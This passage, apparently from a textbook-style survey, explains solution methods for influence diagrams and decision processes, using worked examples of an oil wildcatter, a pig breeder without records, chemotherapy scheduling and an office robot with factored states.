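- For a hidden chance variable, it multiplies each function by the relevant probabilities and sums over the variable's states.

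Two constraints on the order remain. A decision must go after every chance variable it can influence, since otherwise the algorithm would leave out some of its effects. It must also go before everything the decision maker knows when making it. In the three-stage POMDP, S3 must therefore go before A2, and S2 before A1, but A3 can now go first.

The wildcatter's problem can also be solved in this new order. Removing the drilling decision leaves two functions over dry, wet and soaking land, (0, 0, 0) for not drilling and (−70, 50, 200) for drilling. With a test, either action can follow each of the three patterns, which gives eight combinations, and pruning leaves four. Four plans remain after including the test decision and its cost.

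| Plan | Dry | Wet | Soaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither test nor drill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drill without testing | −70 | 50 | 200 |
| Test, drill if closed or open | −38 | 25 | 170 |
| Test, drill only if closed | −17 | 5 | 90 |

The new order puts Oil last. With probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the third plan is the best and is worth 22.5, as before. The new order also solves the problem for every other prior. If a geologist puts the probabilities at 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the best plan in the same four rows is to test, then drill only if the pattern is closed, for an expected gain of 1.25. Hansen therefore proposes a slightly wider definition of an influence diagram, in which a chance variable without parents need not have a probability table.

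### Problems with a longer memory

POMDPs and MDPs both make the Markov assumption, but influence diagrams don't have to. Hansen expects the mixture of histories and beliefs to be most useful where the assumption fails.

In one variation of the maze, a robot that bumps into a wall cannot move at the next stage. Its next position then depends on its previous position and move as well as its present ones. As with the machine's bonus, the diagram needs only a few more arrows, here from each stage to the stage after next, and the algorithm handles the added dependence. When it removes the last decision, the resulting table covers the previous move, which the robot remembers, and the present and previous positions, which are hidden. The table has 4 sets of 4 functions with 23² = 529 entries each, or 8,464 numbers, compared with 92 for the original maze and 52¹⁰ for ordinary elimination. Hansen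 gives these table sizes but no running time for the variation, and the tables may grow as the algorithm works back through the earlier stages.

The same approach covers observations that arrive late, actions that take time to work and payoffs that depend on earlier states, as long as the delay has a fixed limit. Tatman and Shachter had handled such delays only for visible states, because with hidden states their algorithm still conditioned each decision on the full history. In a 1986 dissertation, Tatman judged it impractical to solve almost any reasonable POMDP this way.

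Elimination can also use the independence between parts of a problem. Suppose a choice at stage 1 affects two later decisions that are otherwise unrelated. The usual POMDP algorithm works back one stage at a time with a single value function, so it mixes the two. Elimination keeps them in separate, smaller tables until it reaches the variables they share.

### Turning any diagram into a decision process

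Every finite-horizon POMDP is an influence diagram with a particular structure. Hansen proved a converse for influence diagrams in which the decisions have a fixed order and the decision maker remembers all earlier observations and decisions. Generalised elimination converts any such diagram into an equivalent mixed-observable MDP and solves it stage by stage. A mixed-observable MDP is a POMDP in which the decision maker sees one component of the state exactly and has only a belief about the other.

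Each elimination step becomes one stage of the process, in reverse order, so the last variable eliminated gives the first stage. The state at each stage consists of the variables in the current table, split into observed and hidden ones. If the eliminated variable is a decision, its alternatives are the actions for that stage. If it is a chance variable, the stage has a single dummy action and the variable takes its value at random. The decision maker learns that value only if the variable is observed. Payoffs enter at the stage whose variable brings them into the calculation.

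In the new order, the wildcatter's problem becomes a process with four stages:

1. Chance determines the amount of oil, which stays hidden.
2. The wildcatter decides whether to test.
3. The pattern appears and changes the belief about the oil.
4. The wildcatter decides whether to drill.

In the ordinary order, oil is removed first, so the amount of oil comes last in the process and is drawn with its probabilities given the pattern already seen. No part of the state is hidden when a decision is made, so the process is an ordinary MDP whose states are histories. Hansen proved that ordinary elimination always amounts to solving such an MDP. The two algorithms therefore do the same thing in different orders, and ordinary elimination works with histories because it removes the hidden variables too early to work with beliefs.

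The idea goes back to *A POMDP Approach to Influence Diagram Evaluation* (Hansen, Shi and Khaled, 2016), which adapts Shachter's node-removal algorithm instead of converting the diagram. The algorithm turns the last decision into a strategy node, which holds a list of plans, and the value node holds the value of each plan. As the algorithm removes an earlier decision or observation, it extends the plans by one step and prunes the list. Once only these two nodes remain, the strategy node holds the best strategy as a graph, with an action at each node and an arrow for each observation. For the machine with the alarm, the graph would start with a run, followed by a repair and another run if the alarm sounds, or two more runs if it doesn't. The owner can follow the graph without calculating any beliefs.

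The researchers tried the algorithm on three diagrams, using two different orders for two of them.

| Problem | Hidden variables removed before the observations | Hidden variables kept as long as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Oil wildcatter | Small fraction of a second | Small fraction of a second |
| Maze, ten stages | Out of reach for traditional algorithms | Less than a minute |
| Mildew in a wheat field | Fraction of a second | Unsolved after 30 minutes |

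In the mildew problem, a farmer sees one of four crop conditions and one of four levels of mildew, then picks one of four fungicide treatments, so there are only 64 possible histories. But a plan assigns a treatment to each of the 16 possible pairs of observations, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, plans. Many of them are the best plan for some belief about the crop and the mildew. A program that works with beliefs has to keep all of those, although the farmer starts from one known set of probabilities and needs only one plan.

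Using beliefs is therefore more efficient when there are many histories and few plans worth keeping, which is typical of the last stages of a long problem. Near the start, histories are short and listing them takes less computation. Generalised elimination can switch between beliefs and histories within one problem, because removing the hidden variables from a table turns it back into an ordinary table of histories. The program has to decide when to switch as it runs, since nobody can predict how many functions pruning will leave. Hansen suggests keeping each hidden variable until the ordering constraints require removing it or the table becomes too large, but had not worked out or tested such a rule as of 2021.

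## A pig breeder who keeps no records: decisions with limited memory

Unlike the wildcatter, the machine's owner and the robot, a farmer with too many animals to keep a file on each does not remember every past observation and decision. Lauritzen and Nilsson introduced the limited-memory influence diagram (LIMID) for such cases. In a LIMID, a decision uses exactly the facts with an arrow into it, and the decisions need not have a fixed order.

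Analysts also limit memory on purpose to make a problem smaller. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2013) points out that a policy table can grow exponentially with the length of the history even after the analyst deletes every useless arc. A LIMID lets the analyst delete useful arcs too, which keeps the tables small but may make the best strategy worse and harder to find.

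### The pig

A breeder raises a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is ill. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig for a disease, and the breeder then decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection. The pig is ill in the first month with probability 0.1. The other probabilities depend on the pig's present health.

| | Healthy pig | Ill pig |
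|---|---|---|
| The test is positive | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ill next month, no injection | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Ill next month, after an injection | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the diagram, H is the pig's health, T the test result and D the decision to inject.

```
(H1) ---------> (H2) ---------> (H3) ---------> (H4)
  |             ^ |             ^ |             ^ |
  v             | v             | v             | v
 (T1)           |(T2)           |(T3)           |<Price>
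  |             | |             | |             |
  v             | v             | v             |
 [D1] ----------+[D2] ----------+[D3] ----------+
  |               |               |
  v               v               v
<Cost>          <Cost>          <Cost>
```

A breeder who keeps records remembers all earlier tests and injections, so the problem is a POMDP. The three policy tables then have 2, 8 and 32 rows, as for the machine with an alarm, so there are 2⁴² deterministic strategies. A breeder without records knows only the pig's age and this month's test result, as the drawing shows when read as a LIMID. Each table then has two rows, so each decision has four possible policies: never inject, always inject, inject after a positive test ("direct") or inject after a negative one ("reverse"). With three decisions, there are 4³ = 64 strategies.

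The simplest strategy is never to inject. The probability that the pig is ill is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 in the second month, 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.2 = 0.389 in the third and 0.389 × 0.9 + 0.611 × 0.2 = 0.472 in the fourth. The expected price is 1,000 − 700 × 0.472, or about 669. Injecting every month lowers the final probability of illness to 0.162, but the expected return is about 586 after paying 300 for injections.

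### Improving one policy at a time

Single policy updating starts from any strategy and updates the policy for one decision at a time. It treats the policies for all the other decisions as fixed probability tables, finds the best policy for the current decision, and moves to the next. The procedure stops when a whole cycle through the decisions brings no improvement. It must stop eventually, because there are finitely many deterministic strategies and every change raises the expected utility.

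Lauritzen and Nilsson started from a breeder who tosses a coin each month, which is worth 644, and updated the last decision first.

**Month 3.** An injection lowers the probability of illness at the sale by 0.4 for an ill pig, which is worth 0.4 × 700 = 280, and by 0.1 for a healthy pig, which is worth 70. After paying 100 for the injection, the breeder gains 180 if the pig is ill and loses 30 if it is healthy. Injecting is therefore worthwhile when the probability that the pig is ill is above 30/210, or 1/7. Under the coin-tossing policies for the first two months, that probability is 0.74 after a positive test and 0.07 after a negative one. The best policy is direct, injecting after a positive test and not after a negative one, and it raises the value to 667.

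**Month 2.** With the new policy in place for month 3, a pig that is healthy in month 3 is worth 857 on average and an ill one 514. The difference is only 343 because the breeder has another chance to treat an ill pig. An injection in month 2 now gains 0.4 × 343 − 100 = 37 if the pig is ill and loses 66 if it is healthy, so it is worthwhile only when the probability of illness is above 0.64. After a positive test, that probability is 0.67. The best policy is again direct, by a small margin, and the value rises to 690.

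**Month 1.** A pig that is healthy in month 2 is now worth 782 and an ill one 578. Injecting a pig that is certainly ill in month 1 raises its expected value by only 0.4 × 204 = 82, which is less than the injection costs. The best policy for this month is therefore never to inject, and the value rises to 727.

A second cycle changes nothing, so the result is a local maximum: no change to a single policy can improve it. Here it is also the best of all 64 strategies. Direct is the best policy for month 3 whatever the breeder does before, because the probability that the pig is ill in that month is always between 0.1 and 0.389. Anywhere in that range, a positive test puts the probability above 1/7 and a negative test puts it below. That leaves 16 strategies to compare. The runner-up, which skips both earlier injections and follows the test in month 3, is worth 724.

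The updates need little computation when the breeder keeps no records. Lauritzen and Nilsson group the variables into overlapping clusters and pass tables between them, so that the cluster containing a decision receives everything needed to update it. Without records, the largest cluster has three variables and a table of eight entries, however many months the problem covers. With records, one cluster must contain every test and every injection. For twelve months of tests, that is 24 yes-or-no variables and a table of about 17 million entries.

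### The likeness to policy iteration

Howard's policy iteration for Markov decision processes also improves a complete strategy. It calculates the value of each state under the present policy, picks the best action in each state given those values, and repeats. For the machine with a discount factor of 0.9, if the owner never repairs, a bad machine is worth 20 and a good one 41.6. Repairing a bad machine once would give −3 + 0.9 × 41.6 = 34.5, which is more than 20, so the improved policy repairs bad machines. After one round, this is already the optimal policy found earlier.

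Single policy updating goes through the same two steps as policy iteration, but for one decision at a time. Lauritzen and Nilsson show that if the process never ends and the owner starts with the same policy at every stage, one cycle of single policy updating is exactly one step of policy iteration. When the method updates the first decision, the problem that starts at the second stage is identical to the one that starts at the first, so the same new policy is best there and at every later stage.

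This procedure ends at the global optimum in a Markov decision process, where the owner sees the state, but it can end at a strategy that is only locally optimal for the pig breeder, who does not see the state.

### Two people who cannot see each other's choice

Two colleagues each choose 0 or 1 without knowing what the other picks. They earn 2 if both choose 0, 3 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. The diagram has two squares, one diamond and no information arc.

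If single policy updating starts with both choices at 0, it stays there. It changes only one choice at a time, and changing either alone lowers the payoff from 2 to 0. So (0,0) is a local maximum, although (1,1) has a higher payoff.

Lauritzen and Nilsson advise starting from random policies, which helps in this case. If the second person tosses a coin, choosing 0 is worth 1 to the first and choosing 1 is worth 1.5, so the method moves to 1 and then reaches (1,1). But a random start can still miss the best policy. If the pair also earned 1.5 when the first chose 0 and the second 1, then against a coin toss 0 would be worth 1.75 and 1 would be worth 1.5. The method would choose 0 for the first person and then for the second, and stop at a payoff of 2.

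If the second person can see the first one's choice, the diagram gains one information arc. The method starts from coin tosses and updates the second decision first, where the best policy is to copy the first person. It then updates the first decision to 1, and the pair earns 3 after one cycle.

### Extremal decisions and soluble diagrams

The arc helped because the second person's best policy no longer depended on how the first person chooses. Lauritzen and Nilsson give a graph test for this. A decision d is extremal if

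$$\big(U\cap \mathrm{de}(d)\big)\ \perp\ \mathrm{fa}\big(D\setminus\{d\}\big)\ \mid\ \mathrm{fa}(d)$$

where D is the set of all decisions and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the test for nonrequisite arcs. The condition means that someone who knows d and its parents learns nothing more about the payoffs d can affect from the other decisions and the facts behind them. An extremal decision has a policy that is best whatever policies the others follow.

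The analyst can then treat that policy as a fixed probability table, which turns the decision into a chance node. This may make another decision extremal, and the analyst can repeat the step. If the analyst can convert every decision this way, the diagram is soluble, and one cycle of single policy updating in the same order, starting from random policies, finds the global optimum.

Every diagram with no forgetting is soluble. The parents of the last decision include all the earlier decisions and everything known when they were made. Anything that could make the last decision fail the test is therefore already given, so that decision is extremal. Once it becomes a chance node, the same argument applies to the decision before it, and so on back to the first.

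Memory guarantees solubility, but a diagram can be soluble without it. The machine's diagram with one arc from each state to its action is soluble, because the present state and action block every trail from earlier decisions to later payoffs. Van Merwijk and colleagues note that soluble diagrams are also said to have "sufficient recall", and they proved that the graph test finds every useless observation in such diagrams.

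The diagram for the breeder without records is not soluble. For D3, the trail D2 → H3 → H4 → Price is open because the breeder never sees the pig's health. For D1 and D2, a trail runs from D3 through H4 to the price. The calculation showed that D3 nevertheless has a policy that is best whatever the policies for D1 and D2, but this follows from the example's numbers, not from the graph.

Some diagrams become soluble only after nonrequisite arcs are removed, so Lauritzen and Nilsson's algorithm alternates between the two tests. It looks for an extremal decision, removes the nonrequisite arcs into it and converts it into a chance node. If no decision is extremal, it removes nonrequisite arcs into the remaining decisions and looks again. If there are no such arcs either, no order of updating is guaranteed to work.

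The random start matters even in a soluble diagram. Suppose the second person sees the first one's choice, but the method starts with both always choosing 0. The first person then never chooses 1, so all responses to 1 count as equally good, and the method may leave the second person's response at 0. The first person then has no reason to switch, and the pair stays at 2. Lauritzen and Nilsson point out that two results in Zhang's 1994 work are inaccurate for this reason. Any start that gives every alternative a positive probability avoids the problem.

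Parmentier and coauthors describe the same class of diagrams geometrically. A diagram is soluble if its clusters can be arranged so that, whatever the tables, the joint distributions that strategies can produce form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two achievable distributions is also achievable. The example of the two colleagues who can't see each other fails this condition. They can produce (0,0) every time or (1,1) every time, but not an even mixture of the two, because separate coin tosses won't match in every round.

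### What the records are worth

With records, the best strategy is worth 729 kroner, only 2 more than the best strategy without them. The breeder doesn't inject in month 1, and injects in month 2 only if both tests so far were positive. Lauritzen and Nilsson say that in month 3 the breeder injects if the third test is positive or the first two both were. This last rule is probably a slip, because working through the branches by hand gives it a value of only 726. Reaching 729 requires injecting in month 3 whenever the second or third test was positive.

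The difference concerns a pig that tested negative and then positive. It is ill with probability 0.69 in month 2. For such a pig, injecting at once and then following the test in month 3 is worth 628, while waiting and injecting in month 3 whatever the test shows is worth 639. A breeder without records cannot use the second plan, because by month 3 he or she has forgotten the earlier positive test.

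### An upper bound from extra information

If the example covered a longer period, nobody could calculate the 729 or list every strategy that does without records, so the breeder would not know how good the result of single policy updating was. Lauritzen and Nilsson therefore solve an easier problem in which the decision maker knows more. Extra information cannot hurt, so the value of that problem is an upper bound on what the breeder can achieve without records.

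Adding arcs into each decision from the previous month's health, test and injection makes the diagram soluble, though unrealistic, since nobody can see the pig's health. Last month's health and injection contain everything the past reveals about the pig's present state, so the arcs from last month's test are nonrequisite. One backward cycle gives 732, so the 727 found without records is at most 5 below the best possible. Each policy table has at most eight rows, regardless of the number of months.

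How tight the bound is depends on what extra information the breeder gets. Giving the breeder the pig's present health, as Yuan, Wu and Hansen did with the robot's location, turns the problem into an ordinary MDP worth 746. Revealing the pig's health a month late gives the breeder less information, so the bound is tighter, at 732. This figure also bounds the value with full records, because a breeder who knows last month's health has no use for older records.

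### How well it works and how hard the problem is

The pig problem is still a standard test case. *Risk-averse decision strategies for influence diagrams using rooted junction trees* (2024) uses it as a running example. In *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics*, Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues (2023) randomly generated 50 pig problems with six decisions each. They used a variant of single policy updating that starts from a random strategy and changes one row of a policy table at a time. It found its last improvement within eight seconds in every case and reached the global optimum in 49 of the 50, which they confirmed by solving the problems exactly with integer programming, the subject of the turbine case. According to *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* by Terho, Oliveira and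 colleagues (2026), the commercial program Hugin uses single policy updating by default, so it does not guarantee the global optimum for every limited-memory diagram.

These results are good for one family of problems, but no fast method can do well on all of them unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of problems thought to be hard is easy. The relevant results depend on treewidth. To define it, we group the variables into clusters arranged in a tree, so that the variables in each table appear together in some cluster and the clusters containing any one variable are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster, using the grouping that makes that cluster as small as possible. A tree has treewidth one, and the pig's diagram without records has treewidth two.

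Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, illustrate such diagrams with a game. Players in separate rooms each add a ball to an urn or remove one, without knowing what is in it or what the others did. The urn holds at most two balls, removing a ball from an empty urn puts two in, and the players win if the urn is empty at the end. Four players can always win by agreeing beforehand that the first two will add and the last two will remove, since two additions fill the urn whatever it held at the start and two removals then empty it. Finding the best plan is hard when the same graph has general probability tables.

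They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a strategy exists with expected utility above a given number, even under three restrictions:

- the graph is singly connected, meaning that it has no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows;
- its treewidth is two;
- no variable has more than three states.

The proof translates the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, into a diagram shaped like the urn game. When the treewidth is small, calculating the value of any one strategy is easy, and the difficulty comes from the number of strategies. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012) add in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* that the problem remains hard when no decision has any parents, so large policy tables are not the cause. With 50 such yes-or-no decisions, each policy is a single choice,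 but there are 2⁵⁰ strategies.

Approximating the best strategy can be as hard as finding it. Let θ be the number of probabilities and payoffs needed to specify a diagram. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a strategy within a factor smaller than 2^θ of the optimum when variables may have any number of states, even if the graph is singly connected and has bounded treewidth. For a diagram specified by 50 numbers, that factor is about 10¹⁵. The same limit applies to single policy updating, so if it runs in polynomial time, its worst results can be extremely poor.

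Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, however, give a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for problems in which both the treewidth and the number of states are bounded. It finds a strategy within any chosen percentage of the optimum, in time polynomial in the problem size and in the inverse of the permitted error. The pig problem meets both conditions for any number of months. The scheme may still be slow, because the degree of the polynomial grows with the number of state combinations that neighbouring clusters share. For example, two shared variables with three states each already give a ninth power.

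The exact algorithm in the 2011 paper resembles the pruning of plans for the robot. It eliminates variables one at a time and keeps a list of partial strategies, each with a table of probabilities and a table of utilities. The algorithm drops a partial strategy if another has entries at least as high throughout both tables, since no way of completing the dropped strategy can do better. In the worst case it drops nothing, and the list grows exponentially with the number of decisions. On random diagrams, the algorithm solved problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ strategies.

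### A few memory states

A small, fixed amount of memory is a compromise between a full history and no memory. Wu, Kumar and Zilberstein (2011), in *Influence Diagrams With Memory States*, add a memory node before each decision except the first. Each memory node has the same small number of states, k. Its parents are the previous memory node and whatever the decision maker had newly learned or done by the previous decision. The next decision then depends only on the memory node and the newest facts.

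For the pig, the first memory node depends on the test in month 1. The decision in month 2 depends on this node, the injection in month 1 and the test in month 2. A second memory node summarises these same three things for use in month 3. The algorithm chooses the tables that update the memory along with the injection policies, so the meanings of the memory states are not fixed in advance.

The number of rows in these tables grows linearly with the number of decisions and with k. The number of entries grows with the square of k, because each row of a memory table has k entries. With ten monthly decisions, a breeder has 699,050 rows to fill in with full records, 140 with a two-state memory, and 20 with no memory.

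Wu and his co-workers prove that the loss disappears if each memory node has as many states as its parents have combinations. In the pig problem that means two states and then eight, as many as full records need. But fewer are enough here, because the best strategy with records uses only the first test in month 2 and only the second test in month 3. The breeder can therefore earn 729 by chalking any pig whose last test was positive and updating the mark at each visit.

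To find the tables, they turn payoffs into probabilities, as Cooper did, and treat success as already observed. The algorithm estimates how often each choice goes together with success under the present strategy, makes the choice more likely in that proportion, and repeats. This is expectation maximisation, a standard statistical method. Like single policy updating, it improves a strategy step by step but is not guaranteed to reach the best one. In their experiments it gave good approximate strategies and handled larger problems than existing methods could.

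With a LIMID, the analyst has to know the problem well enough to decide which arcs to delete. Memory states can be constructed automatically for any given k, but the breeder can interpret "last test positive" more easily than "memory state 2".

### Chemotherapy every three months

In medicine, the analyst usually designs the memory by hand. *A Markovian Model for Carcinoid Tumors* (van Gerven and Díez, 2010) models patients with an aggressive type of tumour that arises mostly in the midgut. At each three-monthly visit, the doctor chooses no chemotherapy, a reduced dose or a standard dose. Chemotherapy can shrink the tumour, but it can also damage the bone marrow, sometimes fatally. The model's payoff is quality-adjusted survival, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year, minus a small cost for treatment. Future payoffs are discounted by 5% a year.

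The model is a dynamic LIMID, a limited-memory diagram in which one stage serves as a template for all the later ones. The doctor never sees the tumour's mass or its response to treatment. The policy may use the patient's general health and two memory variables. One records, as a yes or no, whether the patient has ever had severe bone-marrow damage, however long ago. The other counts recent quarters with chemotherapy, up to three.

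Ordinary single policy updating is ruled out because the same policy table applies in every quarter. The table has 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 rows with three alternatives each. Changing one row alters what happens to the patient in later quarters, which affects the best choice in the other rows, so the method would have to compare all 3⁴⁰ possible tables, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. Van Gerven and Díez instead change one row at a time, which takes 120 evaluations per pass but carries a greater risk of stopping at a local maximum. To reduce that risk, they first use simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse strategy, but less often as it proceeds.

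Twenty runs of simulated annealing from random starts all ended at the same strategy, with a value of 1.795. Updating single rows afterwards raised this to 1.798. For this model, updating rows without annealing reached the same strategy. The values cover 40 quarters, since few patients live for ten years.

The resulting policy sorts patients into three groups: those in very poor health, those in better health who have had severe bone-marrow damage, and those in better health who haven't. The number of recent treatments made no difference. The specialists who helped build the model confirmed that they treat patients this way.

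The model has one decision per stage, so it is also a POMDP. Van Gerven and Díez compared the two interpretations but solved only the first.

| | As a dynamic LIMID | As a POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy depends on | A few observed facts chosen by the analyst | The belief about the hidden variables and, in general, all observed facts |
| How the past enters | Through memory variables | Mostly through the belief |
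| Form of the solution | A short table or graph | A partition of the space of beliefs |
| Several decisions per stage | Easy to represent | Hard to represent |

The POMDP still uses the two memory variables, even though a belief already summarises the past, because in this model they also help to determine the patient's health. Removing them would require adding hidden variables for how well the patient responds to chemotherapy and how prone the patient is to bone-marrow damage, and the probabilities for those may be just as difficult to estimate.

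Van Gerven and Díez leave open whether the LIMID or the POMDP gives the higher expected utility. If both were solved exactly on the same model, the POMDP could not do worse, because a doctor who remembers everything can always follow the LIMID's policy. In practice both need approximate methods, and either could do better. The LIMID's policy also depends on which information the analyst chooses to have the doctor remember. It ignores age and sex because van Gerven and Díez assumed that they don't matter for treatment, which they acknowledge may have been wrong.

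## An office robot: states made of many variables

The machine had two states and the maze had 23, few enough to list in a short table. Most systems have far too many states to list, because each state is a combination of separate facts. Boutilier and colleagues use a fuller version of their office robot's problem to show how to describe such a system without listing its states, and when a program can also solve it that way.

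Six variables describe the office.

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Robot's location | Mailroom, coffee room, user's office, hallway, lab |
| Tidiness of the lab | 0 (messiest) to 4 |
| Mail is waiting in the mailroom | Yes, no |
| Robot has mail | Yes, no |
| User has asked for coffee and not received it | Yes, no |
| Robot has coffee | Yes, no |

This gives 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states. The robot has seven actions: it can move clockwise or counterclockwise, tidy the lab, pick up mail, get coffee, deliver mail or deliver coffee. Meanwhile, mail may arrive, the user may ask for coffee, and the lab may get messier. A full transition table for one action has a row for each present state and a column for each next state, so it has 160,000 entries. Each additional yes-or-no variable multiplies the number of entries by four.

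### One step, drawn once

A two-slice diagram is a Bayesian network that covers one step of the process. The left column has a circle for each variable now, and the right column has one for each variable at the next stage. Each next-stage variable has its own probability table, and the arrows into it show which variables determine those probabilities. A network that repeats such a step over time is a dynamic Bayesian network. Here are the arrows and table sizes for two of the robot's actions.

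| Next-stage variable | Depends on, when moving | Entries | Depends on, when delivering coffee | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Location | 25 | Location | 25 |
| Tidiness | Tidiness | 25 | Tidiness | 25 |
| Mail waiting | Mail waiting | 4 | Mail waiting | 4 |
| Robot has mail | Robot has mail | 4 | Robot has mail | 4 |
| Robot has coffee | Robot has coffee | 4 | Location, robot has coffee | 20 |
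| Coffee request | Coffee request | 4 | Location, robot has coffee, coffee request | 40 |
| **Total** | | **66** | | **118** |

The program multiplies entries from these tables to get the probability of a whole state. If the robot tries to move counterclockwise from the office, it reaches the mailroom with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. If there is no coffee request, one appears with probability 0.2. So the probability that the robot is in the mailroom and there is a new request at the next stage is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The program can compute all 160,000 entries of the full table from these 66.

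Unlike the machine's unrolled diagram, a two-slice diagram has one set of tables for every step, so the process is stationary by definition. To get an ordinary influence diagram for 50 stages, the analyst copies the slice 50 times and adds the decisions and payoffs. The slice also describes a process that never ends.

A factored MDP is an MDP whose states are the combinations of values of several variables x₁, …, xₙ, and whose tables split up accordingly:

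$$P(x'\mid x,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_a\big(x_i'\mid \mathrm{pa}_a(x_i')\big),\qquad R(x)=\sum_j R_j(x_{W_j})$$

Here x′ is the next state, paₐ(xᵢ′) are the parents of variable i in the two-slice diagram for action a, and each payoff Rⱼ depends only on a small set Wⱼ of variables. At each stage, the robot loses 3 points if there is an open coffee request, 2 if there is undelivered mail, and 1 for each level of tidiness below 4. With n yes-or-no variables and at most k parents for each, the tables for one action have at most n × 2ᵏ rows in total. For 20 variables with three parents each, that is 160 rows, while the full transition table has about a trillion entries.

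Two effects of one action may depend on each other. Suppose the robot spills its coffee with probability 0.3 when it leaves the hallway, and loses its mail only if it spills, half the time. It then loses both with probability 0.15. Separate tables for coffee and mail would treat the losses as independent and give 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. An arrow within the right-hand column, from the next value of "robot has coffee" to the next value of "robot has mail", represents the dependence.

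Some AI planning languages instead list the possible outcomes of each action. This avoids having to state that unaffected variables keep their values. It works well when effects occur together but badly when they are independent. If an action paints ten parts and each independently takes the paint with probability 0.9, a two-slice diagram needs ten probabilities, while a list of outcomes needs 1,024.

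### Rules inside the tables

The coffee request has the largest table for the delivery action, with 20 rows, but it follows only three rules:

- If the robot is in the office with coffee, the probability of a request at the next stage is 0.05, because it may spill the coffee.
- Otherwise, an open request stays open.
- Otherwise, if there is no request, one appears with probability 0.2.

A decision tree can store such rules. The term has a different meaning here than in the wildcatter example, since each branch point tests a variable and each leaf holds a number. The tree for the coffee request tests whether the robot has coffee, then whether it is in the office, and then, if it still matters, whether there is a request.

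Rules become more important when an influence diagram combines all the actions in one decision node. The request then has four parents: location, robot has coffee, coffee request and action. Its table has 20 × 7 = 140 rows, although location and whether the robot has coffee matter for only one of the seven actions. The graph can't show this, because an arrow is either present or absent for all actions. A tree that first tests whether the action is a coffee delivery reduces the 140 rows to the same three rules. Boutilier and colleagues see this as a general difficulty with the standard way of drawing decisions, since most actions leave most variables unchanged.

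### A backward step over groups of states

The Bellman update for the machine calculated a value for every state. For the robot, it would need an average for each combination of 400 states and seven actions. A program can instead work directly on the rules and calculate one value for each group of states that the rules treat alike. This method, decision-theoretic regression, extends an older AI planning method to uncertain actions. The older method, regression, works back from a goal to the conditions under which an action achieves it.

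To keep the numbers small, suppose for now that only the coffee request matters, and that the penalty also applies to the state after the robot's last action. With no actions left, the value is a tree with two leaves, −3 if there is a request and 0 if there isn't.

With one action left, the program must determine what affects the chance of a request at the next stage. The rules above show this for a coffee delivery, and only the last two apply to any other action. The program multiplies each probability by −3, adds the present penalty and keeps the best action.

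| Request now | Robot in the office with coffee | Best action | Value | States in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Deliver coffee | −3 + 0.05 × (−3) = −3.15 | 20 |
| Yes | No | Any | −3 − 3 = −6 | 180 |
| No | Yes | Deliver coffee | 0.05 × (−3) = −0.15 | 20 |
| No | No | Any | 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6 | 180 |

Four values cover all 400 states, and the program never looked at tidiness or mail.

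With two actions left, the value at the next stage depends on the request, the location and whether the robot has coffee, so the program must find the variables that affect these three. If there is a request and the robot has coffee and is one move from the office, it should move there. The expected value of moving is −3 + 0.9 × (−3.15) + 0.1 × (−6) = −6.435, compared with −9 if the robot does nothing useful.

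| Robot's position, two actions left | Value with a request | Value without |
|---|---|---|
| In the office with coffee | −3.87 | −0.75 |
| One move from the office with coffee | −6.435 | −0.843 |
| Anywhere else, or without coffee | −9 | −1.68 |

There are now six groups. In the office with coffee and no request, the robot should now keep the coffee and wait, which is worth −0.75, rather than deliver it at once, which is worth −0.87. With only one action left, it should deliver.

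### When the tree grows

If only coffee counts, the tree can't grow beyond 20 groups, one for each combination of location, request and coffee. The other penalties remove this limit. Suppose the robot is in the office with coffee, mail and one action left, there is a coffee request, and no other mail is waiting. Delivering the coffee lowers the expected penalty by 3 − 0.15 = 2.85. Delivering the mail lowers it by 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, since new mail arrives with probability 0.2. The robot can't do both, so the two tasks together are worth 2.85 rather than their sum, 4.45.

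The penalties are a sum of three small tables, but the value function isn't, because the robot chooses one action for all three tasks. It comes to depend on every variable that affects any task. For the same reason, the d-separation test keeps all six information arcs into the earlier decisions in the unrolled influence diagram, so each of those decisions has a policy table with 400 rows. A tree may still need fewer leaves because some variables matter only in some situations, though the size of the model doesn't guarantee this. For example, a robot in the office with coffee and an open request may do best to deliver the coffee whatever the state of the lab.

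In experiments that Boutilier and colleagues describe, the value function for a manufacturing problem with 1.7 million states fitted into a tree with 40,000 leaves, and the tree method took less than half the time of a standard algorithm. On problems built so that the tree grows only in proportion to the number of variables, it was faster by many orders of magnitude. On problems built so that every state has a different value, it took about 100 times as long as the standard algorithm, because it did the same arithmetic and also built a complete tree. Such problems can still have very short descriptions. For example, if ten yes-or-no variables earn 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, ten small payoff tables produce 1,024 different totals.

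Trees grow partly because they have to copy a branch wherever it applies. Decision diagrams store each branch once and let several paths lead to it. *SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 1999) illustrates the difference with a factory that bolts two parts together. The result depends on seven yes-or-no variables, so a full table needs 128 entries. A tree needs 11 tests and 12 leaves, and a decision diagram needs seven tests and two leaves. On problems with up to 63 million states, the diagrams for optimal value functions had up to thirty times fewer nodes than the trees. For one problem with 1.7 million states, the optimal value function had only 178 different values, and its diagram had fewer than 2,200 internal nodes.

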